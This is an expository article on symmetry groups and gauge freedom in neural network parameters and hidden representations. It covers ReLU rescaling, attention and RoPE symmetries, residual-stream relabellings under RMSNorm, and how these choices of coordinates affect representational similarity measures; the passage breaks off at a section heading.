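# Symmetry groups and gauge invariance in learned neural network representations

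## What does it mean for a neural network to have a symmetry?

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves some chosen property of it unchanged. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift of a few pixels. Researchers use this idea to describe what a neural network has learned, applying it to the numbers stored in the network, the data it processes, and the coordinate axes that describe its internal activity. The mathematics they use is group theory, the algebra of transformations and how they combine. They also borrow the vocabulary of gauge theory from physics for transformations that change only how a thing is described.

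### Layers, weights and hidden activations

A neural network is a function that works in simple steps, its layers. A network with one hidden layer takes a list of numbers x, for example the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of offsets (biases), and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. σ is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases, together called the parameters θ, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

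The intermediate list h(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁) contains one entry, called an activation, for each hidden unit, and is the network's hidden representation of x at that layer. Larger networks have many layers, each with its own hidden representation. We can observe the function f by feeding in inputs and reading the outputs. The parameters θ are one way of writing f down, and there may be others.

### Groups, actions and group representations

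A square looks the same after a rotation of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Doing any two of these rotations in succession has the same effect as doing one of the four. For example, rotating by 270 degrees and then by 180 makes 450, which has the same effect as rotating by 90. The four rotations form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives three conditions for this rule: it is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc); an identity element e changes nothing; and every element g has an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it.

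The numbers 0 to 4 form another group under addition modulo 5. Composing two of them means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 2 is 3.

A group action describes what the elements of a group do to the points of a set. It takes a group element g and a point s to a point g·s, such that e·s = s and g·(h·s) = (gh)·s. For example, the four rotations act on the points of the square. The integers modulo 5 act by addition on five seats around a table, where the number a takes each seat to the one a places along. The orbit of a point is the set of all points that the group takes it to. The orbit of a corner of the square is all four corners, and the orbit of the centre is the centre alone.

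A group representation ρ assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group, with ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h), so the group acts on lists of numbers by matrix multiplication. For the square, the quarter turn gets the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying that matrix by itself gives minus the identity, which is the matrix for the half turn. Addition modulo 5 can act on the brightness values of five pixels arranged in a ring. The number a moves every value a places round the ring, and its matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere.

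Some group representations break up into smaller ones. The five shift matrices all leave the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so they preserve the line through it. They also preserve two planes, one of lists that trace a single full wave around the ring and one of lists that trace two. The line and the two planes together account for all five dimensions (1 + 2 + 2 = 5). An irreducible representation, or irrep, is a group representation with no smaller subspace (other than zero) that all its matrices preserve.

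Whether a group representation is irreducible can depend on the numbers allowed. No line in the ordinary plane survives a quarter turn, so the rotations of the square are irreducible there. Over the complex numbers they are not, because the quarter turn merely multiplies the vectors (1, i) and (1, −i) by −i and i. The two planes of the five-pixel ring split in the same way. Over the complex numbers, addition modulo 5 therefore has five irreps, one for each frequency k from 0 to 4, and each assigns to a the single number

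e^(2πika/5).

Multiplying complex exponentials adds their exponents, so the number for a + b is the product of the numbers for a and b. For addition modulo any p, the irreducible representations (irreps) correspond to the p frequencies of Fourier analysis.

Different irreps respond differently to the same transformation. *What a collective can hold in common* (Salahshour, 2026), a theoretical study of animal groups, uses the coordinates (cos mθ, sin mθ) for an angle θ. With m = 1, they record a direction, such as the way to food, which a half turn reverses. With m = 2, they record an axis without a preferred end, which a half turn leaves unchanged.

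The word "representation" has two unrelated meanings in this literature, and the survey by Zhao and colleagues uses both. A hidden representation is the vector of activations that a network layer computes for an input. A group representation is a rule that assigns a matrix to each element of a group. Both meanings apply when a group acts by matrices on a layer's hidden representations.

### Invariance and equivariance

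Suppose a group acts on the inputs of a function f. The function is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged:

f(gx) = f(x) for every g and every x.

It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way:

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is the action of the same group element on outputs. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing. On the ring of five pixels, the total brightness is invariant under shifts. The list of differences between each pixel and its neighbour is equivariant, since moving the picture two places round moves the differences two places round.

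*Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates invariance and equivariance with images. A network that classifies pictures as dogs or cats should give the same answer wherever the animal sits in the frame, which is invariance under shifts. A segmentation network labels every pixel with the thing it belongs to, and its mask has to move with the animal, which is equivariance. The same network may well need both. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook treatment, explains that image classifiers commonly apply a series of convolutional layers, which slide one filter over the whole image and are equivariant to shifts, followed by a pooling step that averages over positions and is invariant.

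The task determines which transformations count as symmetries. *Geometric Deep Learning* contrasts microscope slides of tissue, which mean the same thing when flipped over, with road signs, whose mirror images may mean something else.

### Three places where a symmetry can sit

The first kind of symmetry, a parameter symmetry, changes the weights θ but leaves the network's function unchanged: f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x. A simple example is a single ReLU unit with incoming weight 3, outgoing weight 4 and no bias. For the input 2, the activation is 6 and the output is 24. Doubling the incoming weight to 6 and halving the outgoing weight to 2 raises the activation to 12 but leaves the output at 24. For the input −2, the activation and output are zero before and after the change. No experiment on inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart, although their hidden activations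 differ by a factor of two.

This works because ReLU is equivariant to positive scaling, meaning that ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z) for any positive s. A positive factor applied to the incoming weight therefore also multiplies the unit's output, and the outgoing weight can cancel it. A negative factor does not work, because ReLU would output zero for inputs that used to give a positive output. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (Terin, 2026) gives the general case. Each hidden unit i gets its own positive factor sᵢ, which multiplies the unit's incoming weights and bias and divides its outgoing weights. If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the hidden representation h becomes Dh and f stays the same. Terin also checked this numerically on a small trained network and found that over 200 random rescalings, the average change in output never exceeded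 about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

A symmetry can also be in the data or the task, in which case it transforms the inputs and leaves the weights fixed. Take a network with two ReLU units, incoming weights 1 and −1, and outgoing weights 1 and 1. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x, so its output is invariant when the input changes sign. The sign change swaps the two hidden activations, which are (2, 0) for the input 2 and (0, 2) for the input −2. The hidden layer is therefore equivariant but not invariant, and the group representation acting on it maps the sign change to the matrix that swaps the two coordinates.

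Neither kind of symmetry implies the other. The single unit with weights 3 and 4 has a parameter symmetry, but it gives 24 for the input 2 and 0 for −2, so it is not invariant under the sign flip. But the two kinds do interact. Rescaling the first unit of the absolute-value network by a factor of 2 changes the hidden representations of 2 and −2 to (4, 0) and (0, 2). The function and its invariance stay the same, but the sign flip now acts on the hidden representations by the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (½, 0) instead of swapping their coordinates. Someone looking only for swapped coordinates would therefore miss the symmetry in the rescaled network.

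The third place is in local frames, which are sets of axes that can differ from point to point. Weather services record wind as an eastward and a northward component, and each place on the globe has its own east and north. Turning the axes by 30 degrees in Paris and 70 degrees in Lima changes the recorded numbers by a different rule in each city, but it doesn't change the wind. Cohen, Weiler and colleagues (2019) used this fact to build networks for data on curved surfaces in *Gauge Equivariant Convolutional Networks and the Icosahedral CNN*. No smooth choice of axes covers the whole sphere, so they designed the computation to give consistent results under any local choice.

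Someone who makes a claim of this third kind about a trained network treats the inputs as the points and holds that the natural axes for hidden features rotate from one input to the next. Comparing features at two inputs then requires a connection, which is a rule for carrying a frame (a set of axes) from one input to the other. A frame carried around a closed loop may come back rotated, an effect known as holonomy.

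### What "gauge" means

Physicists use the word "gauge" for changes of description that leave the thing described unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) traces the word to Hermann Weyl, who in 1918 proposed a theory in which lengths at distant points cannot be compared directly. To write down numbers in this theory, one must first choose a measuring scale, or gauge, at every point, and the choice is conventional. Physicists kept the term even though Weyl's theory failed on empirical grounds.

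An older example is the electric potential, commonly called voltage. James Clerk Maxwell described a closed metal vessel with objects inside. Charging the vessel raises the potential of everything in it by the same amount, without physically affecting the contents. Only differences in potential matter there, so the zero point can be chosen freely. Witten (2017) draws the general distinction in *Symmetry and Emergence*, where a global symmetry is a property of a physical system, whereas a gauge symmetry is in general a property of a description of the system. Philosophers still argue over how much of a potential is mere description, but machine learning has borrowed only the idea that a description can be redundant.

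Gauge freedom is the freedom to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. For a ReLU unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight, the pairs (3, 4), (6, 2) and (1, 12) all give the same function and lie on one orbit of the rescaling group. The product of the two weights is 12 everywhere on the orbit, so it is gauge-invariant and can describe the function, while the incoming weight alone depends on the choice of gauge. Fixing the gauge means picking one member of each orbit by some rule, such as taking the pair with equal weights, here √12 or about 3.46 each.

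A gauge transformation is global if it makes the same change at every point and local if the change can differ from point to point. In Salahshour's example, three animals know that food lies to the east, but each measures angles from its own zero direction. If their zeros point east, south and west, they record the direction of the food as 0, 90 and 180 degrees, and each pair needs a dictionary to convert one animal's angle into the other's. If all three turn their zeros by the same amount, the transformation is global, and every recorded angle changes but the dictionaries remain correct. If only the second animal turns its zero, the transformation is local, and both its recorded angle and the two dictionaries linking it to the others must change. The dictionaries act as a connection.

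In physics, "gauge" normally refers to local symmetries. The *GMP notes*, lecture notes from Durham University, describe a gauge group as one that acts independently at different points of space and time, and call "gauge symmetry" a misnomer for a redundancy. Locality and redundancy are separate ideas, though. *Emergent gauge symmetries* (2021) stresses that a symmetry can vary from point to point without being a gauge symmetry.

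Machine learning papers mostly use "gauge symmetry" to mean a redundancy, without requiring it to be local. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term for any changes to weights and biases that leave the output unchanged. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, takes a hidden representation h(x) with d entries, which feeds into a linear layer W, and replaces h(x) with Dh(x) and W with WD⁻¹. Here D can be any member of GL(d), the group of invertible d-by-d matrices, and the output is unchanged because WD⁻¹Dh(x) = Wh(x). The same D must apply to every input, since the next layer has one weight matrix for all inputs and could not in general undo a change that varied with x. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy*, set out to measure how features twist along paths of inputs, but they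 too define a gauge transformation as a change of basis that does not depend on the input.

Some papers do use local symmetries. Cohen and colleagues allow a separate change of frame at each point of a surface. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026) applies local bases of 32 dimensions each to the hidden representations of language models and measures their mismatch around loops. "Local" can also refer to position inside the network. *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine* (2023) calls its gauge symmetry local because a change at one place affects only neighbouring parts of the network. ReLU rescaling is local in this sense, since each hidden unit has its own factor and only the weights next to the unit change. It is global across inputs because the factor is the same for every x.

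## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged?

In many parameter symmetries, including the rescaling of a ReLU unit, a change passes through the activation function and the next layer undoes it. In the network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, we can multiply W₁ and b₁ by an invertible matrix g. If σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z) for every z, where ρ(g) is also an invertible matrix, the new hidden representation is ρ(g) times the old one, and replacing W₂ with W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ restores the original output. The activation function determines which matrices g satisfy this condition.

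### Hidden units

Permuting the units in a layer commutes with any activation function that acts on every unit in the same way. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, therefore only changes the order in which the next layer adds up their contributions. A layer of 10 distinct units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings that all compute the same function.

Sign flips pass through odd activation functions, meaning those with σ(−z) = −σ(z). The standard example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. A tanh unit with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 4 computes the same thing as one with weights −3 and −4, because the two minus signs cancel. The survey by Zhao and colleagues catalogues these cases and others. For a layer of h units, the main ones are:

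| Between W₁ and W₂ | Changes g that cancel | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a linear network) | all invertible matrices | GL(h) |
| The same function for every unit | permutations | S_h |
| tanh for every unit | permutations and sign flips | B_h |
| ReLU for every unit | permutations and positive rescalings | S_h combined with h positive factors |
| Radial rescaling, z ↦ f(‖z‖)z | rotations and reflections | O(h) |

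A larger network has the symmetries of its parts, so each row applies to any two adjacent layers of a deep network with the right function between them. With batch normalisation, the next layer doesn't have to compensate for a positive factor on a unit's incoming weights, because rescaling the unit's input to a standard spread across a batch of examples removes that factor.

Newer activation functions have changed the list. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has no rescaling symmetry. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, which is more than double, so halving the outgoing weight would not compensate for doubling the incoming one. Rescaling returns in a different form in the SwiGLU block, which computes

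W₂[Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where Swish is another smooth function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. No nonlinear function acts on W_up x, so we can multiply a row of W_up by some factor and divide the matching column of W₂ by it.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, turn a text into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector x for each position. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head has four matrices. For position m, a head computes a query W_Q x_m and compares it with the key W_K x_n of each position n. Up to a constant factor, the resulting score is their inner product:

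s_mn = (W_Q x_m)ᵀ(W_K x_n) = x_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_n.

The softmax function converts the scores for position m into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these to take a weighted average of the values W_V x_n, and W_O maps the average to the head's output.

The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Let d_k be the length of a query, and let A be any invertible d_k-by-d_k matrix. Replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves the product unchanged, because the two middle factors in W_QᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K cancel. For example, a query (1, 2) and a key (3, 0) give a score of 3. If A adds the query's second coordinate to its first, the query becomes (3, 2), the key becomes (3, −3), and the score is 9 − 6 = 3 again.

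The value and output matrices have a similar symmetry. Averaging commutes with multiplication by a matrix, so W_V and W_O affect the output only through the product W_O W_V. For any invertible B, we can therefore replace W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_O B⁻¹ without changing the function. The layer also adds the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads makes no difference.

Some models add a bias to each query and key, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that the biases transform along with their matrices. It also notes that softmax gives the same attention weights if we add one number to all of a query's scores. A key bias does this by adding its inner product with the query to every score. In attention without position-dependent keys, the key bias can therefore take any value without affecting the output.

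Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that, under some conditions, changes of basis and reorderings of heads are the only changes to the four matrices of each head that leave an attention layer's function unchanged. If two attention layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a layer with twice as many heads whose output is always zero. They showed that heads with different products W_QᵀW_K cannot cancel one another, so each head of one layer must pair off with a head of the other that has the same W_QᵀW_K and the same product of value and output matrices. Two ways of factoring the same full-rank product differ only by an invertible matrix and its inverse.

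The conditions are that the products have full rank and that no two heads in a layer share the same W_QᵀW_K. Two heads with the same W_QᵀW_K would always produce the same attention weights, so only the sum of their products W_O W_V would matter, and we could move part of one head's product to the other. A product without full rank would have several essentially different factorisations. Randomly initialised weights meet both conditions almost surely.

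Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, arrived at the same group for a family of transformers that includes GPT-2 and BERT. For h heads with values of length d_v, it is

G_max = (GL(d_k)^h × GL(d_v)^h) ⋊ S_h.

The symbol ⋊ indicates that permuting the heads also permutes their matrices A and B. The theorem requires the projection matrices to have full column rank and each head's attention to be separately controllable ("head-wise attention controllability"). The proof first finds all the infinitesimal symmetries. It then shows that two equivalent layers must have the same attention weights up to the order of the heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent.

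Wang and Wang also tested the theorem on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes from outside it caused large errors. The test confirms that the listed changes are symmetries. It can't rule out symmetries they didn't test, so the claim that the list is complete depends on the proof.

We can count how many directions in weight space these symmetries make redundant. In a model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a head size of 64, each head has one free 64-by-64 matrix A and another B. This gives

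12 × 12 × 2 × 64 × 64 = 1,179,648

redundant dimensions, in line with Wang and Wang's figure of over 1.1 million for a model with 110 million parameters. They make up about 1% of the model's parameters, or about 4% of its attention matrices. The permutations add no dimensions, because they jump between separate points. Free key biases would add another 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 dimensions. Since G_max does not include shifts of the key bias, the theorem is best read as a statement about the matrices.

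### Rotary position encoding and shared keys

The scores above do not account for word order. Early transformers encoded it by adding a position-dependent vector to each input. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, explain that adding fixed sinusoidal vectors leaves the symmetry group unchanged because it changes only the inputs, and the matrices still appear in the same products.

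Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, changes the score itself. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The score becomes

s_mn = (W_Q x_m)ᵀ R (W_K x_n),

where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two positions. R now sits between the two weight matrices, so Aᵀ and (Aᵀ)⁻¹ no longer meet. They cancel only if Aᵀ commutes with R at every distance.

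In the earlier example, suppose R is a quarter turn. It takes the original key (3, 0) to (0, 3), whose score with the query (1, 2) is 6. It takes the changed key (3, −3) to (3, 3), whose score with the changed query (3, 2) is 15. The change of basis, which previously left the function unchanged, now alters it. Plain rescaling still leaves the function unchanged, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes. Doubling the query to (2, 4) and halving the key to (1.5, 0) gives 6 again after the quarter turn.

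The matrices that commute with every R can rotate and scale each pair of coordinates, but they can't mix pairs that turn at different speeds. Each pair has two free numbers, an angle and a scale, so the query-key group of a head of size 64 has 64 dimensions instead of 4,096. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes this as a drop from d_k² to d_k per head. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so their group keeps all 4,096 dimensions. With RoPE, the 12-layer model above would have 12 × 12 × (64 + 4,096) = 599,040 redundant dimensions, about half as many as without it.

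Tran and colleagues proved that no other symmetries of the four matrices remain under RoPE, again assuming full rank and distinct heads. They also suggest that the smaller group helps explain RoPE's popularity, since the same number of weights can now express more functions. Counting dimensions supports this in the sense that fewer weights are redundant. But the count doesn't show that RoPE attention can compute everything plain attention can, or which functions are useful.

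Many models also save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Every query matrix in the group must cancel any change to the shared key matrix, so they must all use the same A. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) proved in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that, for attention without RoPE, one pair of matrices A and B per group gives all the equivalent settings close to any generic setting of the weights. If 12 query heads share 4 key-value heads, a layer has 4 such pairs instead of 12.

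### The residual stream

The changes so far involve only one layer or two neighbouring layers. Transformers also have a running d-dimensional vector h at each position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Changing its coordinates requires changing weights throughout the model. If h becomes Gh, where G is a rotation or reflection, each matrix W that reads from the stream must become WGᵀ, and each matrix W that writes to it must become GW. Since GᵀG is the identity, WGᵀGh = Wh, and the queries, keys and hidden units inside each layer stay the same.

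The matrices alone would allow any G in O(d), but the normalisation steps, which keep the stream at a steady scale before or after each layer, are more restrictive. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) works out which G the two common kinds, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, allow. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square before applying the gains.

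Without its gains and offsets, LayerNorm maps the vector (1, 3), which has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, to (−1, 1). Flipping the sign of the first coordinate gives (−1, 3), which has mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and LayerNorm maps this to (−1, 1) as well. This flip is not a symmetry, because the output would have to be (1, 1). Flipping both signs is a symmetry, since (−1, −3) has mean −2 and maps to (1, −1). Reordering the coordinates is also a symmetry because it doesn't change the mean or standard deviation. LayerNorm therefore allows permutations, optionally combined with a sign flip of the whole stream. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, and squaring removes signs, so each coordinate can flip independently. Its group is B_d, the signed permutations, which has 2^d × d! elements.

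Rotations also preserve the root mean square, but the gains exclude them. RMSNorm multiplies coordinate i by its own gain γᵢ. After a rotation that mixes two coordinates with different gains, reproducing the original scaling would also require mixing coordinates, which separate gains cannot do. Sweeney proved that B_d contains every allowed rotation and reflection if no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalisation layer. In a check of five public checkpoints, including Llama-3.2-1B, up to 345 coordinates had the same gain as another coordinate within a single layer, but no pair had equal gains in every layer.

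Full rotations become possible again once we remove the gains. We can do this without changing the function by multiplying each column of the matrix that follows an RMSNorm by the matching gain, then setting all the gains to 1. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this conversion, which it credits to Ashkboos and colleagues, and notes that LayerNorm needs an extra centring step. After the conversion, a function-preserving change can apply any G in O(d) to the residual stream. Sweeney's theorem covers the narrower case in which the gains stay in place and each coordinate can change only its position and sign. Following "coordinate 17" from one copy of a model to another requires this narrower group.

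### Tests of the residual-stream symmetries

Sweeney tested the theorem by applying random allowed relabellings to seven pretrained models and comparing their logits, the raw scores that a model outputs. The largest change was 0.000128, for the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which is the size of accumulated rounding errors. Independent sign flips are not allowed for GPT-2, because it uses LayerNorm, and they changed its logits by as much as 105.8. Omitting one part of an allowed relabelling also changed the logits. On a version of TinyLlama with added biases, failing to transform the biases that write to the stream changed them by 10.1.

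Sweeney's adapter test shows that using the wrong group causes problems in practice. An adapter is a small set of weight changes that specialises a model for a task. Sweeney trained one on Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of sentences. He then relabelled the base model with a known random signed permutation and tried several ways of transferring the adapter to the relabelled model. He repeated the test on TinyLlama-1.1B, with 200 test examples instead of 872.

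| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter on the original model | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabelled model without an adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied without changes | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter moved by the permutation, without signs | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter moved by the full signed permutation | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On Qwen, getting the permutation right but the signs wrong was as bad as having no adapter. The loss can be this large because random signs flip about half the coordinates of the update. Each flipped coordinate is off by twice its size, so its squared error is four times its square. The expected squared error is therefore twice the squared norm of the whole update.

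Steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, gave a similar result. Under the full signed permutation, their effects on sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in TinyLlama stayed the same to within 0.00003, but the ten largest coordinates of each vector had almost entirely different indices afterwards.

Sweeney knew the correct relabelling in all of these tests because he had applied it himself. The theorem does not establish whether any such relabelling relates two separately trained models.

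### What "complete" covers

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if it connects any two weight settings that compute the same function. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that permutations and sign flips form a complete group for one-hidden-layer tanh networks, if the network has no superfluous units. Completeness is harder to prove for ReLU networks. In two-layer ReLU networks, permutations and positive rescalings form a complete group unless two units switch on and off at the same boundary.

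A small example shows what goes wrong in the excluded case. For any number c,

ReLU(x + c) − ReLU(−x − c) − c = x.

Changing c shifts two hidden biases and the output bias without changing the function, and no rescaling or permutation produces this shift. Deeper ReLU networks can have other such hidden symmetries. The survey reports experiments by Grigsby and colleagues in which the probability that a network had no hidden symmetries rose with the width of its layers and fell with its depth.

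Other symmetries exist only at particular weight settings. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the example of a ReLU unit that never switches on, whose outgoing weights can take any value. If two hidden units are identical, we can shift outgoing weight from one to the other as long as the sum stays the same. Completeness theorems exclude these cases by assuming generic weights, but a trained network's weights may not be generic.

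A complete list of symmetries for every layer may still be incomplete for the whole model. Nguyen and Montúfar give a condition under which the continuous symmetries of the parts account for all those of the whole. The condition is that two weight settings give the same overall function only if every part also computes the same function. Stacked linear layers violate it, since replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ changes both layers but leaves their product W₂W₁ unchanged. Relabelling the residual stream violates it too, since this changes every layer's function but not the model's. Wang and Wang describe the group of a whole model as the product of its layers' groups, which leaves out these relabellings because it contains only changes that can be made to each layer independently. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete characterisation of the symmetries across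 the layers of deep models.

Some researchers now search for further symmetries automatically. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, require only that the output stay the same on a fixed batch of inputs, rather than on every input. Suppose two hidden units both have activation 2 on some input, and their outgoing weights are 3 and 4, so the output is 6 + 8 = 14. If we change the first unit's incoming weights so that its activation rises to 4, it contributes 12. Lowering the second unit's outgoing weight to 1 restores the total of 14. On an input that produces different activations, the original and changed weights would generally give different outputs.

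With k inputs in the batch, k units can compensate for a change in one other unit as long as the k-by-k matrix of their activations is invertible, because finding their new outgoing weights means solving k linear equations in k unknowns. Zhao and colleagues proved that these compensated changes form a group action. They also showed that a large class of smooth, output-preserving changes can be broken into steps that each involve at most k + 1 units.

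Their search method trains a neural network to generate changes to the weights. It penalises changes in the output, and also any failure of successive changes to combine as a group action requires. On small linear and ReLU networks, it recovered the known changes of basis and rescalings. The researchers then applied it to one layer of Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, for a fixed text of 16 tokens. The learned change shifted the logits on that text about 129 times less than a random change of similar size. Removing the compensating part of the learned change made the shift 49 times larger. The learned change is therefore an approximate symmetry of the model's outputs on those 16 tokens. It doesn't contradict the attention theorems, which require equality on all inputs.

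## What can be read from hidden activations if their coordinates are arbitrary?

Researchers often study a hidden layer by measuring how similar its activations are for different inputs, commonly with cosine similarity. This is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cain shows that a high cosine need not mean that a network treats two inputs alike, because changing the basis from h to Dh and adjusting the readout W to match can change the cosines without changing the output.

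Suppose two inputs have the hidden representations (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the next layer applies the weights (2, 3). The outputs are 2 and 5, and the cosine similarity between the representations is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Stretching the second axis tenfold and dividing the second weight by ten changes the representations to (1, 0) and (1, 10) and the weights to (2, 0.3). The outputs are still 2 and 5, but the cosine similarity falls to 1/√101, or about 0.10.

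Cain applied such changes to trained networks. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the cosine between two inputs moved by 0.13 on average, and no prediction changed. Each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of 0.72, or about 8 shared neighbours out of 10. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, Cain also varied the strength of the change. When D stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, about 37% of inputs got a different nearest neighbour. A pure rotation left the cosines unchanged.

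### Which measures survive which changes

Replacing every activation h with Dh changes the inner product of two activations u and v from uᵀv to uᵀDᵀDv. If D is a rotation or reflection, DᵀD is the identity, so every inner product stays the same. More quantities have values that don't depend on the choice of coordinates when the group of allowed coordinate changes is smaller.

| Allowed changes | Quantities that stay the same |
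|---|---|
| GL(d) | rank; what a linear readout can recover; canonical correlations |
| O(d) | also lengths, cosines, Gram matrices and linear CKA |
| B_d | also the sizes of single activations, up to their order |
| S_d | also the signs of single activations |

Anything a linear readout can find in h, it can also find in Dh for any invertible D. If a readout w separates cats from dogs using h, wD⁻¹ does the same using Dh. Canonical correlation analysis finds the directions in two layers that correlate best, so it doesn't depend on the axes of either layer. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) centres the two layers' Gram matrices and computes the cosine between them, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. Cain groups the two methods as ways of reducing dependence on coordinates, but only canonical correlation analysis is unaffected by stretching an axis.

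If a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, and the hidden representations are linearly independent, some invertible D maps them onto any other linearly independent set of the same size. A measure that is invariant under all of GL(d) and computed from these vectors alone must therefore give the same result for every such set. It can't show which inputs the network treats as similar unless there are more inputs than dimensions.

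Another option is to fix the gauge. Cain suggests whitening, which sets D = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over the data. If two versions of a layer differ by an invertible matrix, their whitened activations differ only by a rotation or reflection, so their cosines agree. But these cosines don't measure what the network uses, because whitening gives every direction equal weight whether or not the output depends on it. In the digits network, the eigenvalues of Σ ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, and whitening set them all to 1, so the weakest direction counted as much as one that was originally about 2,400 times stronger.

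### How far geometry can vary while the function stays fixed

A general D would require an extra matrix between the hidden units and the readout. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the geometry can vary when the network keeps its form, with one hidden layer and the same nonlinear function on every unit. The paper describes the geometry by the Gram matrix, which is the sum of v_j v_jᵀ over all units, where v_j lists the activations of unit j on every input. The effect of a symmetry can therefore be tracked unit by unit.

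They proved that the symmetries they consider act on these lists through three operations and their inverses. Addition introduces units whose combined effect on the output is zero. Duplication replaces a unit with several copies that split its outgoing weight. Scaling multiplies a unit's activations by a factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor.

The absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the inputs 2 and −2 the hidden representations (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose cosine is 0. Adding a third unit that computes ReLU(x + 4) and has outgoing weight zero doesn't change the network's output, but the hidden representations become (2, 0, 6) and (0, 2, 2), whose cosine is 0.67. Scaling the new unit up by ten raises the cosine to 0.99, and the output still doesn't change.

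For ReLU networks, Theiss and colleagues group units by the boundary at which they switch on or off. For each boundary q, they multiply every unit's outgoing weights by the length of its incoming weight vector (including the bias) and add up the results to get a total β_q. If β_q is not zero, the function has a kink at that boundary, and every network on the orbit needs a unit there. The Gram matrix then splits into two sums:

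HᵀH = Σ γ_l f_l f_lᵀ + Σ γ_k u_k u_kᵀ.

The columns of H are the hidden representations. The first sum is the essential part, which comes from features f_l at boundaries needed for the function, and the second is the auxiliary part, which comes from all other features u_k. Scaling can give the coefficients γ any positive values. In the example above, the first two units are essential and the third is auxiliary.

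This freedom matters for neuroscience, where researchers compare a network's Gram matrix with one computed from brain recordings. They often score the match by correlating the entries above the two matrices' diagonals. Theiss and colleagues proved that the range of scores that networks computing the same function can get grows with each added ReLU unit, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the test inputs are affinely independent, which is typical for a modest number of large images, the score can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference matrix. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough, which is 44 extra units for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100.

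### The XOR networks

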